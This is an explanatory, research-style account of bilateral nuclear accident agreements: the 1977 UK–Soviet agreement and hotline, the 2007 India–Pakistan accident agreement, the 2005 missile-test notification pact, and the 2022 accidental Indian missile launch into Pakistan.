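Ministers gave Allaun no reasons for or against an agreement, so their motives are best inferred from the government's wider policy. *Britain, European Security and the Cold War, 1976–9* (Okamoto 2014) describes a government that wanted to keep Britain's traditional influence in Europe while an economic crisis forced it to cut defence spending. Its policymakers tried to make up for smaller military contributions with diplomatic ones. An accident agreement suited that policy because it cost little, removed no weapons, and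 gave Britain an agreement with Moscow like the one France had.

Okamoto also concludes that the prime minister, James Callaghan, preferred the status quo and had no strategy for European security beyond keeping NATO stable under American leadership. A government like that would find it easier to adopt an arrangement its two main nuclear allies already had than to propose a new one.

Britain did not accept every Soviet proposal for reducing the risk of war. The voting records in SIPRI's yearbook show that it abstained in November 1976 when the UN General Assembly invited states to examine a Soviet draft treaty on the non-use of force. In December 1977, ten weeks after signing the accident agreement, Britain voted against setting up a committee to work towards such a treaty, joined only by the United States, China and Albania. NATO reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first if it was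 losing a conventional war, and a general promise not to use force, unlike the accident agreement, could have brought that policy into question.

It is uncertain whether Britain consulted the United States, but it would have been odd not to. Good relations with the United States were central to Callaghan's policy, and Britain's main nuclear force consisted of submarines carrying American-built Polaris missiles. The United States also kept its own nuclear weapons in Britain, so an accident there could have involved a weapon that the United States was obliged to notify the Soviet Union about under the 1971 agreement. The two allies would have needed to settle which of them would send the notification.

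The Americans also had less reason to object than in 1972, because a separate agreement, like the French one, gave Britain no say over the 1971 US–Soviet agreement.

The Soviet Union had wanted British participation for years, as its approaches of 1971 and 1973 showed. By 1977 Soviet leaders were also making one arms control proposal after another, as the chronology in SIPRI's yearbook shows:

- In May the Soviet Union and its allies repeated a call for European states, the United States and Canada to promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other.
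- In September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered to suspend underground nuclear tests for a period if Britain and the United States did the same.
- In October Leonid Brezhnev suggested that no military exercise in Europe should involve more than about 50,000 to 60,000 men.
- In November Brezhnev proposed that all states stop producing nuclear weapons at the same time.

All of these would have restricted what Western forces could do, and most needed the consent of many governments, whereas the accident agreement needed only Britain's. It may have been especially welcome in a year when talks with Washington were going badly. In March Gromyko had rejected American proposals to cut missiles and bombers, calling them one-sided. But Moscow may have agreed simply because it would have been hard to explain refusing Britain an agreement after giving France one.

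### What the agreement covers

The British government published the text as a command paper, Cmnd. 7072, listed in UK Parliament's *Agreement on the prevention of Accidental Nuclear War* (1978). When an MP asked in 1984 how nuclear-armed states would notify each other of an accidental release, a defence minister answered that the agreement "further clarified" the arrangements with Moscow (Hansard, 1984). The following year the same minister grouped it with the American and French agreements as measures for reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war (Hansard, 1985).

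According to the preamble of FCDO's *Agreement on the Improvement of the Direct Communications Link* (1987), the British and Soviet governments took into account "the obligations set out in Article I" of the 1977 agreement when they decided to modernise their hotline. The American and French texts both begin with a promise to maintain safeguards. If the British text does too, the two governments regarded a faster hotline as one of those safeguards. If Article I instead deals with notification or urgent messages, the connection is even more direct, because either government would send these over the hotline.

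None of these statements gives the notification threshold, so it is unclear whether Britain followed the American condition about a risk of war, the French one about harmful effects, or neither. The statements also do not specify what each side must do after an incident, whether the two must consult, or how long the agreement lasts.

### A formal agreement instead of letters

Britain and the Soviet Union signed a formal agreement divided into articles, whereas France had used an exchange of letters. Both forms are equally binding, but a formal agreement is a little easier to use later because both governments sign a single document and negotiators can refer to a particular article, as they did in 1987.

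Britain probably used a formal agreement out of habit in dealing with Moscow more than from any wish to outdo the French. The two governments had also used one for their hotline in 1967, and they signed another in 1986 on preventing incidents at sea (FCDO, 1987). The 1986 agreement requires naval commanders to observe the international collision rules strictly, provides for meetings between the parties, and allows either side to leave on six months' notice.

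The formal text did not give Parliament more control either. Under a convention dating from the 1920s, British governments laid treaties that needed ratification before Parliament for 21 sitting days. This agreement took effect on signature, so MPs had no such period to examine it. The command paper came out in the Treaty Series for 1978, after the agreement had taken effect. Despite his questions, Allaun had no opportunity to comment on the wording before it bound the country.

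Ministers counted the agreement as arms control. In January 1978 Evan Luard, a Foreign Office minister, gave Parliament a list of Britain's main commitments on weapons and methods of warfare, printed in full in Hansard (1978). The list included the agreement with Moscow, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on biological weapons. The agreement was the only entry that Luard described as bilateral and, unusually for the list, it neither banned nor limited any weapon.

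### The London–Moscow hotline

Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on 25 August 1967 to connect the prime minister's residence with the Kremlin, according to the UK Parliament's *Agreement concerning the Establishment of a Direct Communication Link* (1967). The link used teleprinters, machines that type out a message at the other end of a line. It was ten years old when the two governments signed their accident agreement. The American and French hotlines to Moscow also preceded those countries' accident agreements with the Soviet Union.

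On 31 March 1987 the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement in Moscow to replace the teleprinters with an encrypted fax link. The title page of the British printed text gave London as the place of signing, and the printers issued a correction a year later. Fax could carry maps and diagrams as well as text, which would help a government show where an accident had happened. The new link was to use both satellite and cable channels, and the teleprinters were to stay in service until it was working.

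The British government was to write in English and the Soviet government in Russian. This lets the sender write quickly and precisely, but the receiver has to translate under pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union had avoided this problem with their numbered ATOM messages. The 1987 agreement contains nothing similar, though it allowed the agencies in charge of the link to work out rules for operating it.

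Those agencies could choose the equipment, settle technical problems and change working procedures simply by having their experts sign the minutes of their meetings. The governments could therefore keep the link up to date without negotiating a new treaty each time. Each side paid for the equipment and lines on its own territory, and the two split the cost of the international sections equally.

The 1987 agreement covers how the link works and who pays for it. It creates no duty to send a message, so any obligation to report a weapon accident has to come from the 1977 agreement. British ministers told Parliament in 1982 that the arrangements between the nuclear powers concerned were "regularly tested" (Hansard, 1982).

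The two governments later added a separate agreement for civil nuclear accidents. FCDO's *Agreement on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1990) also provides for exchanges of information about how each country runs its nuclear facilities. It builds on an international convention adopted in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster. That convention requires notice of reactor accidents that could affect other countries but leaves notice of weapon accidents voluntary, so it could not replace the 1977 agreement.

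### Whether it still applies

In January 1988, the British government still included the 1977 agreement in a list of its agreements with the Soviet Union that it gave Parliament (Hansard, 1988). Russia's 1992 promise to continue carrying out Soviet treaties covers the agreement on its face. Britain and Russia also kept their direct connection, and UK Parliament's *Agreement on the Establishment of Direct Secure Telephone Links* (1993) records an agreement between them for secure telephone lines from 10 Downing Street to the Kremlin.

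The accident agreement therefore probably still binds Britain and Russia, but a statement from either government that named it would be much stronger evidence. Parliament's treaty database records no termination, but this is weak evidence because its entry for the agreement also omits the parties and the date of signing.

Researchers have continued to cite the agreement since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, including Alberque and colleagues in 2026. It is unclear whether British and Russian officials have raised it with each other since the invasion. A breakdown in relations does not by itself end a treaty, so neither government would have needed to reaffirm the agreement to keep it in force.

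## The India–Pakistan agreement of 2007

India and Pakistan signed the fourth accident agreement in New Delhi on 21 February 2007, almost thirty years after Britain signed its agreement with the Soviet Union. It is the only one that does not include Moscow. A missile takes three to four minutes to fly between the two countries, according to a defence analyst quoted in SpaceWar's *India And Pakistan Agree Pre-Notifications On Missile Tests, Hotline* (2005). They also share a long land border, so fallout from an accident in one country could drift into the other. The agreement refers to both dangers, mistaken war and radiation.

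### From the 1998 tests to the Lahore memorandum

Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In October their foreign secretaries, the top officials in their foreign ministries, exchanged proposals for avoiding war. Neither government published the proposals, but Gagné reconstructed them from interviews with officials in *Nuclear Risk Reduction In South Asia*. India suggested an agreement to prevent the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons from starting a nuclear war. Pakistan proposed a "strategic restraint regime", which would have reduced nuclear risks but also cut conventional forces, where India had the advantage. An agreement on accidents was easier to reach because it didn't require either side to give up weapons.

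The prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore on 21 February 1999, and their foreign secretaries signed a memorandum of understanding there the same day. In its third clause, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Lahore Declaration* (1999), each side agreed to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident" that could create a risk of nuclear war between them, or of fallout "with adverse consequences for both sides". Nine months after the tests, India and Pakistan had a written duty to notify each other. They still had to choose a channel for the messages, and their experts were supposed to work out the technical details by the middle of the year.

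Pakistan had secretly sent troops across the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, and by May the two armies were fighting near Kargil. The war killed 474 Indian soldiers and airmen, according to Gagné. In October the Pakistani army overthrew Sharif. The military had never recognised the Lahore documents, according to *Indo-Pakistan Talks 2004*, a commentary from an Indian defence institute. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) adds that another military standoff in 2001 and 2002 prolonged the stalemate. Pakistan's military government agreed to work from the memorandum only in June 2004, when nuclear experts from the two countries met in New Delhi.

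### Eighteen months of drafting

India gave Pakistan a draft nuclear accident agreement at the experts' meeting of 5–6 August 2005. The Indian government told Parliament that the draft followed from the Lahore memorandum (Lok Sabha's *Agreement on Ballistic Missile Tests Between India and Pakistan*, 2005). The two sides first discussed it in Islamabad the following April. Tariq Osman Hyder of the foreign ministry led the Pakistani team, which included an arms control director from the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal (Dawn's *Pact to reduce risk of N-accidents discussed*). The Indian negotiator, K. C. Singh, told reporters that India would not use nuclear weapons first, so the danger came from accidents and "not from intent". Hyder called the progress "quite rapid" and expected to finish in July (Mail & Guardian's *Pakistan, India reduce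 risk of 'accidental' nuclear war*, 2006).

The scope of the agreement narrowed during these months. In January 2006 the two governments were still negotiating about accidents "or Unauthorized use of Nuclear Weapons", according to Chaudhry in *Pakistan, India to continue sustained dialogue for settlement of Kashmir dispute*. Their April statement and the signed text mention only accidents. It is unclear why they dropped unauthorised use. One possible reason is that a government would find it more embarrassing to admit losing control of its own forces than to admit a technical failure. Pakistan may have been especially sensitive about this, because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's secret sales of nuclear technology had already raised doubts about its controls.

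In July 2006 bombs on Mumbai's trains killed 200 people, and India and Pakistan held no peace talks until November (Suhrawardy, *Islamabad, Delhi Agree on Measures to Combat Terror*, 2006). They initialled the agreement at those talks. The Indian cabinet's security committee approved it on 18 January 2007, according to Rediff's *India, Pak to sign pact to reduce N-risk* (2007).

The weekend before the signing, a firebombing of the Samjhauta Express, a train between India and Pakistan, killed 68 people from both countries. The ministers still met as scheduled, and India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said that doing so reaffirmed both countries' commitment to dialogue, as Suhrawardy reported in *India, Pakistan Sign Nuclear Deal* (2007). Singh and Hyder signed the agreement eight years to the day after the Lahore memorandum.

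Mishra and Ahmed (2014), an Indian and a Pakistani analyst, presume in *Cooperative Measures to Support the Indo-Pak Agreement on Reducing Risk from Accidents* that the two governments mainly wanted to show the world that they were responsible nuclear powers. That would help explain why they held the ceremony on the planned date despite an attack. Calling it off would have suggested that terrorists could interrupt their work on nuclear safety.

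### Borrowings from the 1971 agreement

The drafters almost certainly worked from the 1971 US–Soviet agreement or a text copied from it. Their joint statements don't mention the 1971 agreement, but several passages of the 2007 agreement are too similar to it to be a coincidence.

| Subject | 1971 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | "as it deems necessary, its existing organizational and technical arrangements" | "as it deems necessary, existing national measures including organizational and technical arrangements" |
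| Conduct after an incident | "act in such a manner as to reduce the possibility" | "act in such a manner as to reduce the possibilities" |
| Other channels | "including diplomatic channels, depending on the degree of urgency" | "including diplomatic channels depending upon the urgency of the situation" |

The borrowing probably began with the Lahore memorandum. Its phrase "accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident" is the 1971 wording without "any other". The French–Soviet letters of 1976 are a less likely source because, unlike the memorandum and the 2007 agreement, they never mention nuclear war.

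People who worked on South Asian security knew the American precedents well. Gagné cited the 1971 agreement among the Cold War measures that India and Pakistan might adapt. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in South Asia*, a CSIS working group report, printed a US–Soviet agreement and its protocols as an annex, alongside the Lahore texts. This shows only that such models were known, so the matching words are much better evidence.

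The drafters left out the 1971 agreement's duties to report unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems and interference with those systems. If an Indian radar mistakenly showed a missile coming from Pakistan, the 2007 agreement would not require India to ask Pakistan about it. With a flight time of three or four minutes, an answer might come too late anyway.

### Which accidents a government must report

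India's Ministry of External Affairs publishes the signed text of the *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*. Article 1 requires each country to maintain and improve its measures against accidents with nuclear weapons under its control. Each government decides what is necessary, as in the 1971 agreement.

Article 2 begins with a broad duty. The two governments must notify each other immediately of any accident relating to nuclear weapons, under their jurisdiction or control, that could create either of two risks:

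- radioactive fallout "with adverse consequences for both sides"
- the outbreak of nuclear war between the two countries.

The duty to report fallout covers accidents that fall short of the 1971 US–Soviet threshold of a possible detonation and a risk of war. In the 1968 crash near Thule, for example, the bombs scattered radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A similar crash beside the India–Pakistan border could require notification even if nobody mistook it for an attack.

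Article 2 requires a government to report only accidents that may cause an "international transboundary release" that matters for radiological safety "or have security implication for the other Party". The wording about releases resembles that of the 1986 convention on civil nuclear accidents.

The sentence is ambiguous. It could require a government to report an accident that either may send significant radiation across the border or has security implications for the neighbour. But "have security implication" could also describe the release, and then a government would never have to report an accident that sent no radiation across the border. The first reading makes more sense, because the article begins by covering accidents that could start a war, and the second reading would exclude one that looked like an attack but released no radiation. Mishra and Ahmed also take the first reading.

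On that reading, the limit hardly affects accidents that could start a war, since they all have security implications. It matters more for radiation, because neither country has to report a trace of plutonium that instruments detect across the border but that poses no danger to health. The word "only" also gives a reluctant official something to cite when arguing against reporting an accident.

The agreement does not define an accident. Mishra and Ahmed recommend that the two countries settle on a working definition, and quote the US Department of Defense's, which includes unauthorised launches and the theft or loss of a weapon. In ordinary speech, a missile that an officer fires without orders is not an accident, and the negotiators had removed unauthorised use from the agreement's title. India and Pakistan could therefore disagree about whether the agreement requires notice of such a launch.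 The Lahore memorandum clearly requires it, but governments often use memoranda for promises they do not intend to be legally binding.

### Two invented accidents

Suppose a Pakistani truck carrying an assembled warhead catches fire 30 kilometres from India. The warhead's conventional explosives go off without causing a nuclear explosion, but they throw plutonium dust into the air while the wind is blowing towards India. Pakistan must report this accident because the dust could harm people in both countries and may cross the border in amounts that matter for health. A possible release across the border is enough to require a report, so officials in Islamabad cannot wait for Indian instruments to detect the dust.

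An accident like this is more likely in a crisis. According to Mishra and Ahmed, published accounts suggest that both countries store the nuclear cores of their warheads separately from the other parts. Crews would have to assemble the warheads under great pressure, just when each government would be most suspicious of the other.

Suppose a technician drops a warhead component in an underground store in southern India, more than a thousand kilometres from Pakistan. The casing cracks and radioactive material contaminates two workers, but the filters keep it inside the building. India has no duty to report this, because the accident threatens nobody in Pakistan and gives Pakistani commanders no reason to fear an attack.

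The same accident could fall within the duty if it happened during a military crisis. If India evacuated the base and sent convoys of other warheads to a new store, Pakistani intelligence officers who saw the convoys might conclude that India was preparing to fire. The accident would then have security implications for Pakistan and could create a risk of war, even though no radiation had escaped.

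In each case the government that had the accident makes the judgement. It has to estimate how far radiation might travel, or how its movements look to an adversary whose fears it may not understand. The agreement provides no inspectors or joint body to review the decision. If India kept quiet about the accident in its underground store, Pakistan would probably never learn of it.

Once an accident qualifies, the government responsible must immediately take the measures needed to minimise its radiological consequences. This replaces the 1971 duty to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Under Article 3, each side must also avoid actions that the other could misinterpret. If the accident is likely to affect the other country, the government responsible must send that country "relevant information" without delay. The agreement does not specify what is relevant. Health officials would want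 to know the wind direction and the material released, and military commanders would want to know whether other weapons were being moved.

### The hotlines

Article 4 requires the two governments to use the hotlines between their foreign secretaries and between their directors general of military operations (the officers in charge of army operations), or any other suitable link they agree on. They may also use diplomatic channels, depending on the urgency.

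The military hotline is the older of the two named hotlines. *India, Pakistan Hold Nuclear Talks* (Kohlmeier, 2004) reports that officers had already used it to ease tension after violence on the Kashmir border. At the experts' meeting in June 2004, the two governments agreed to upgrade and secure it and set up a new line between the foreign secretaries for nuclear matters (Rediff, 2004). In August 2005 they planned to open the new line that September. Mishra and Ahmed report that the two countries have since moved the military line to fibre-optic cable.

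The prime ministers also have a hotline, which Benazir Bhutto and Rajiv Gandhi established in 1989. Their successors used it in October 1997, when tension along the Line of Control was high. Article 4 does not name this hotline, and an Indian or Pakistani accident notice would normally go to a senior civil servant or a general. The Soviet Union's hotlines with France and Britain, by contrast, connected the leaders' own offices.

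That official would probably not run the nuclear forces. News of an accident in Pakistan would have to pass from the Strategic Plans Division to the foreign ministry or the army's operations staff, then to India, and then to the political leaders there. Each step takes time and may introduce errors in the technical details. Mishra and Ahmed recommend attaching a nuclear scientist or a disaster specialist to the offices at both ends, so that someone there knows what to ask.

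India and Pakistan have not publicly agreed on anything like the six ATOM messages of 1976. The Diplomat's *Looking Back at the 1999 India-Pakistan Lahore Declaration* (2022) criticises the lack of clarity on the channel and the information to send. With two named hotlines and an open-ended alternative, officials in one country could wait by one telephone while a message arrived on another, though they would have a second line if the first failed.

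### Secrecy, review and exit

Article 5 forbids either government to pass on information it receives under the agreement unless the other consents. The 1971 agreement and the French–Soviet letters have no such rule. It is probably meant to make the two governments more willing to report accidents. Pakistan would be reluctant to tell India about a warhead accident if Indian diplomats could use the message in Washington as proof that Pakistan's arsenal was unsafe.

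The confidentiality rule lets a government disclose information that concerns the environment, public health or safety, so India could warn a neighbour about approaching fallout without asking Pakistan. These exceptions would cover most information about a radioactive release. The rule therefore mainly protects military details, such as the type of weapon or where it was stored. It also applies only to information obtained under the agreement, so each government can publish what it learns from its own radiation monitors.

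Article 6 does not change the two countries' rights and duties under existing international agreements. Article 7 lets them consult, "as mutually agreed", on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments, so neither government can insist on a meeting.

Article 8 gives the agreement a term of five years, which the two governments may extend by agreement for five years at a time. Either can withdraw on six months' written notice. The 1971 agreement has no fixed term or withdrawal clause. A fixed term gives India and Pakistan a regular occasion to discuss the text, but the agreement lapses if they don't extend it. A government that wanted to end it could decline to renew, which is easier to explain than a formal withdrawal. The two governments first extended the agreement in 2012, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal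 for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017).

### The missile test agreement of 2005

The 2007 agreement has no article on missile launches because India and Pakistan had already covered missile tests in a separate notification agreement, signed in Islamabad on 3 October 2005. That agreement fulfilled another promise in the Lahore memorandum and applies to flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea. India's Ministry of External Affairs published the text as *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*.

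A government must name a five-day launch window and give notice at least three days before it opens. The notice goes through the foreign ministries and embassies on a standard form, which states the dates and confirms that the test will follow the agreed safety distances, but does not name the missile or the launch site. Each country must also issue the usual public warnings to aircraft and ships, but the notice to the other government is confidential.

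A missile's launch site and planned path must be at least 40 kilometres from both the international border and the Line of Control, and its planned impact area must be at least 75 kilometres from both. India and Pakistan thus ruled out tests across their shared border and agreed to announce all other tests, whatever their direction, whereas the 1971 duty covers only launches towards the other country.

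The ballistic missile agreement's main omission is cruise missiles, which fly under power and can change course. Pakistan tested its first on 11 August 2005, five days after negotiators settled the agreement's terms. The agreement also excludes surface-to-air missiles, and India tested two of them on the day it was signed. A Pakistani embassy official told Arms Control Today that the limits reflected reservations on both sides (*India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact*).

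Adding cruise missiles would be difficult because the two countries use them differently. The Indian analyst Manpreet Sethi told The Diplomat that Pakistan intends its cruise missiles to carry nuclear warheads, while India mostly intends its own to carry conventional ones. If both had to announce every cruise missile test, India would disclose more about its conventional forces than Pakistan would.

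The 2005 missile agreement has stronger provisions for staying in force than the accident agreement. According to PA-X, a database of peace agreements, it requires annual consultations, and its five-year term renews automatically unless a government decides otherwise. If relations became so bad that officials stopped talking, the accident agreement would expire at the end of its term, but the missile agreement would continue.

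## The India–Pakistan agreement in practice, 2007 to 2026

India and Pakistan have publicly extended their nuclear accident agreement twice, in 2012 and 2017. The second extension ran out on 20 February 2022, and neither government appears to have announced a third. Seventeen days later an unarmed Indian missile crashed in Pakistan, and the Indian government took two days to acknowledge it. It is uncertain whether the agreement was in force on the day of the crash or is in force now.

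### The renewals and February 2022

The first extension came out of regular talks. In December 2011, officials at a sixth round of expert-level talks on nuclear confidence-building measures recommended that their foreign secretaries extend the agreement for another five years. Both foreign ministries then announced the extension, which took effect on 21 February 2012, according to Dawn.

By 2017 the talks had stopped. Dawn reported that Pakistan proposed an extension a few weeks before the term ended, and that India accepted in a note verbale, an unsigned diplomatic note. According to the High Commission of India in Islamabad, the old term ended on 20 February 2017. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the new term, 2017 to 2022, on 21 February.

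The agreement remains in force until 20 February 2027 if the two governments exchanged notes again in early 2022 on the usual terms. Otherwise it lapsed, and they would have had to agree to revive it.

There is little evidence that the agreement was renewed after 2017. In *Fragmented Global Nuclear Order* (2026), Zeb lists it among the measures "in place" between the two countries, and the Stimson Center also treated it as current in 2024. Neither mentions a renewal after 2017, so both may have assumed that the agreement continued.

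The evidence that the agreement lapsed is no better. The spokesperson for Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) did not mention the agreement at a briefing on 18 February 2022, but in 2017 the ministry announced the extension only after the old term had ended. The two governments could also have renewed the agreement privately, since the 2017 extension took only a proposal and a reply.

### The 2014 study and its proposals

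Sitakanta Mishra and Mansoor Ahmed studied the agreement as visiting scholars at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Officials had reportedly discussed additional measures when they extended the agreement in 2012, but Mishra and Ahmed found no public information on those measures or on how either country was carrying out the agreement. They knew of no nuclear weapon accident in India or Pakistan, so there may have been nothing to report. But they thought it unreasonable to assume that both countries had kept their weapons safe without difficulty.

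Mishra and Ahmed identified four questions that the agreement leaves open: which channel to use, which agency to notify, what information to send, and whether the two countries would respond to an accident separately or together. For the information to send, they suggested borrowing the list in the 1986 convention on civil nuclear accidents, which includes the accident's time, exact location and nature, its known or assumed cause, and how it is likely to develop. Both countries belong to the convention, though India objected that it did not cover all accidents and Pakistan rejected its provisions on settling disputes.

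Mishra and Ahmed also proposed that each country set up a single agency of scientists, disaster managers and decision-makers, with a dedicated line between the two agencies. Such an agency could analyse a technical message faster than a diplomat. But they acknowledged that a single point of contact might make it easier to block all information when relations worsened.

Because both governments would hesitate to discuss their own arsenals, the study recommended starting with less sensitive subjects:

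- Indian and Pakistani specialists could jointly study accidents in other countries.
- Doctors from both countries could plan and train for radiation emergencies.
- Officials could ask to observe American exercises for nuclear weapon accidents.
- The two governments could exchange data on releases from one civilian nuclear plant each on the Arabian Sea coast.

Mishra and Ahmed also wanted talks on giving notice of cruise missile tests, which the 2005 missile agreement does not cover. They admitted that some of their proposals might not yet be acceptable to either side.

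Neither government appears to have adopted any of them. Most would have required official talks, and the last round on nuclear measures took place in December 2012, before the study came out. That year, Pakistan had proposed exchanges on nuclear safety and an agreement on early notification of nuclear emergencies. According to the Stimson Center, India answered that multilateral arrangements already served the purpose. By 2024, the two countries had not signed a new nuclear agreement in 17 years and had no process for reviewing the old ones.

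### The missile that landed near Mian Channu

On 9 March 2022, at about seven in the evening Indian time, an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a missile during maintenance. Pakistan's air force detected it near the Indian town of Sirsa and tracked it as it turned sharply towards Pakistan, according to Pakistani reports cited by Zeb. The missile fell near Mian Channu, in Pakistani Punjab, more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan according to The Wire, an Indian news site. It damaged civilian property but killed nobody.

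The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* pointed out that the missile's speed and range matched those of the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. A BrahMos can fly at nearly three times the speed of sound and cover 100 kilometres in about two minutes, so even a prompt Indian message would probably have arrived after the crash. It could still have helped Pakistani commanders judge whether they were under attack and whether more missiles would follow.

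At a briefing the following week, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described how the two governments had communicated:

- **10 March:** Pakistani military officers described the crash to the press. The foreign ministry summoned the Indian chargé d'affaires, India's senior diplomat in Islamabad, to protest.
- **11 March:** India's defence ministry issued a press statement admitting the launch.
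- **12 March:** Pakistan put a list of questions to India, demanded a joint investigation and summoned the Indian diplomat again.
- **14 March:** Pakistan's foreign minister wrote to the president of the UN Security Council and the secretary-general, asking the Council to demand that India take part in a joint investigation.

In its statement, India blamed "a technical malfunction" and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, noted that the statement did not include an apology. On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that India had learned only later that the missile had landed in Pakistan, according to FORCE's *Defence Minister Addresses the Parliament on Missile Misfire into Pakistan*.

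Singh's account explains little of the delay. The air force unit must have known almost at once that a missile had left its launcher, and by 10 March Pakistan had announced where it landed. India could have reported an accidental launch without knowing the missile's location.

According to Zeb, a Pakistani researcher, India did not use the hotline between the directors general of military operations, the one between the foreign secretaries, or any informal channel. Zeb is openly hostile to the Indian government, but the Stimson Center also reports that the Indian foreign secretary did not call, and Pakistan's own chronology includes no hotline call. Article 4 of the 2007 agreement covers requests for urgent information as well as notices, so if the agreement was in force and applied to the launch, Pakistani officers could have used the military hotline to ask about the missile they were tracking.

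Pakistan's complaints covered much more than the delay. It asked why the missile had not destroyed itself, whether India kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile (Pakistan's Press Information Department, *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile*, 2022). The national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, wanted an investigation into whether the launch had been an accident (Arab News, *Pakistan wants investigation into 'real circumstances' surrounding India's missile launch*, 2022). The US State Department had no indication that it was not an accident (Dawn, *Pakistan demands joint probe into Indian missile fiasco*, 2022).

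### Whether Article 2 required India to notify Pakistan

Article 2 of the 2007 agreement sets several conditions, and India had a duty to notify only if the launch met all of them.

| Condition | Case for a duty to notify | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement is in force | The governments may have renewed it privately | The last announced term had ended 17 days earlier |
| There is an "accident relating to nuclear weapons" | Many Indian media reports describe the BrahMos as nuclear-capable, and "relating to" is a broad phrase | The missile was unarmed, and a 2017 US intelligence report lists two versions of the BrahMos as conventional |
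| The weapon is under India's "jurisdiction or control" | An Indian unit launched it from Indian territory | Only if the agreement covers nuclear weapons alone, since none was involved |
| The accident could create a risk of harmful fallout or nuclear war | Pakistan could have mistaken the missile for an attack and retaliated | There was no nuclear material aboard, and relations were fairly calm |
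| It may cause a significant release across the border or "have security implication" for the neighbour | A missile crossing the border has obvious security implications | On the narrower reading, only a release of radiation counts |

The best argument for a duty to notify is that Pakistani radar operators could not see what the missile was carrying, so an unarmed missile could have led to the same mistaken retaliation as an armed one. The Indian government came close to conceding this danger in March 2023, when it opposed a dismissed officer's case in the Delhi High Court. It told the court that the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

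But Article 2 covers an accident that risks war only if it also relates to nuclear weapons. The missile was unarmed and of a type that US intelligence lists as conventional, so its launch probably did not. The US Department of Defense's definition, which Mishra and Ahmed quoted as a possible model, would not have covered the launch either, because it requires an event involving a nuclear weapon or its components. Article 2 therefore probably did not require notice, even if the agreement was in force.

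The negotiators limited the 2007 agreement to nuclear weapon accidents, which left out the kind of event that happened in 2022. The United States and the Soviet Union had prepared for such an event with the ATOM 444 message of 1976. The Lahore memorandum of 1999 fits the 2022 event better than the 2007 agreement does, because its duty to notify does not require that a nuclear weapon be involved. The memorandum may never have been legally binding, but India could still have honoured it.

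If Article 2 did apply, India broke it by failing to notify Pakistan immediately. India would also have struggled to claim that it had sent the "relevant information" required by Article 3. The Wire found that neither the 75-word press statement of 11 March nor Singh's speech identified the missile, its launch site or the service that fired it.

### Whether the 2005 missile agreement applied

The 2005 agreement covers only flight tests of ballistic missiles, so it did not cover the BrahMos, a cruise missile that was launched accidentally while its crew was carrying out maintenance. A government also cannot give the required three days' notice of an unintended launch. The agreement's minimum distances from the border apply only to planned launch sites, flight paths and impact areas.

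The Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* nevertheless observed that India took 48 hours to confirm the launch "despite" the 2005 agreement. This is a weak legal point but a reasonable comment on the agreement's purpose, because two governments that warn each other before harmless tests have already accepted that an unexpected missile is dangerous.

The exclusion of cruise missiles was deliberate. According to the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, India rejected a Pakistani proposal in 2005 to include them. The Stimson Center argues that notice of cruise missile tests would have left Pakistan better prepared for the 2022 launch. Such notice would have helped with a test that went wrong, but it would have made little difference to a launch during maintenance, because India would have had no test to announce. A duty to report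 accidental launches of any missile would have been more useful.

Pakistan did not accuse India of violating either agreement in its main public statements. A year later, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed in *Pakistan reiterates its concern on India's irresponsible firing of BrahMos supersonic missile* that the launch had violated international law, the UN Charter, the rules on state responsibility and civil aviation rules. Pakistani officials were looking for legal grounds, so they had good reason to cite any clear breach of a bilateral agreement. They may have doubted that either agreement covered the launch, or known that the accident agreement had expired.

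The 2005 agreement has also had problems. India tested a submarine-launched ballistic missile in 2016 without telling Pakistan, according to the Stimson Center, and both countries have failed to give notice of some short-range tests. But they usually announce ballistic missile tests, so their record under this agreement is much easier to judge than their record on accidents.

### India's inquiry and what followed

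An Indian air force court of inquiry investigated the launch without Pakistani participation and heard 16 witnesses. On 23 August 2022 the government dismissed three officers whom the air force held primarily responsible, according to the defence publication Janes. In March 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box, which led to the launch. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* reports that the air force put the cost to the government at 250 million rupees.

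This explanation came two years after the accident, in a domestic employment dispute. It concerned how the missile was handled, whereas India's first statement had mentioned only a technical malfunction. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reports that one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, told the court that the air force's account was misleading and concealed important facts.

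Pakistan rejected the inquiry the day after the dismissals. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022) that individual human error could not explain away faults in the whole system, and that India had still not explained its delay in admitting the launch. The ministry repeated its demand for a joint investigation, which India had not agreed to by March 2023.

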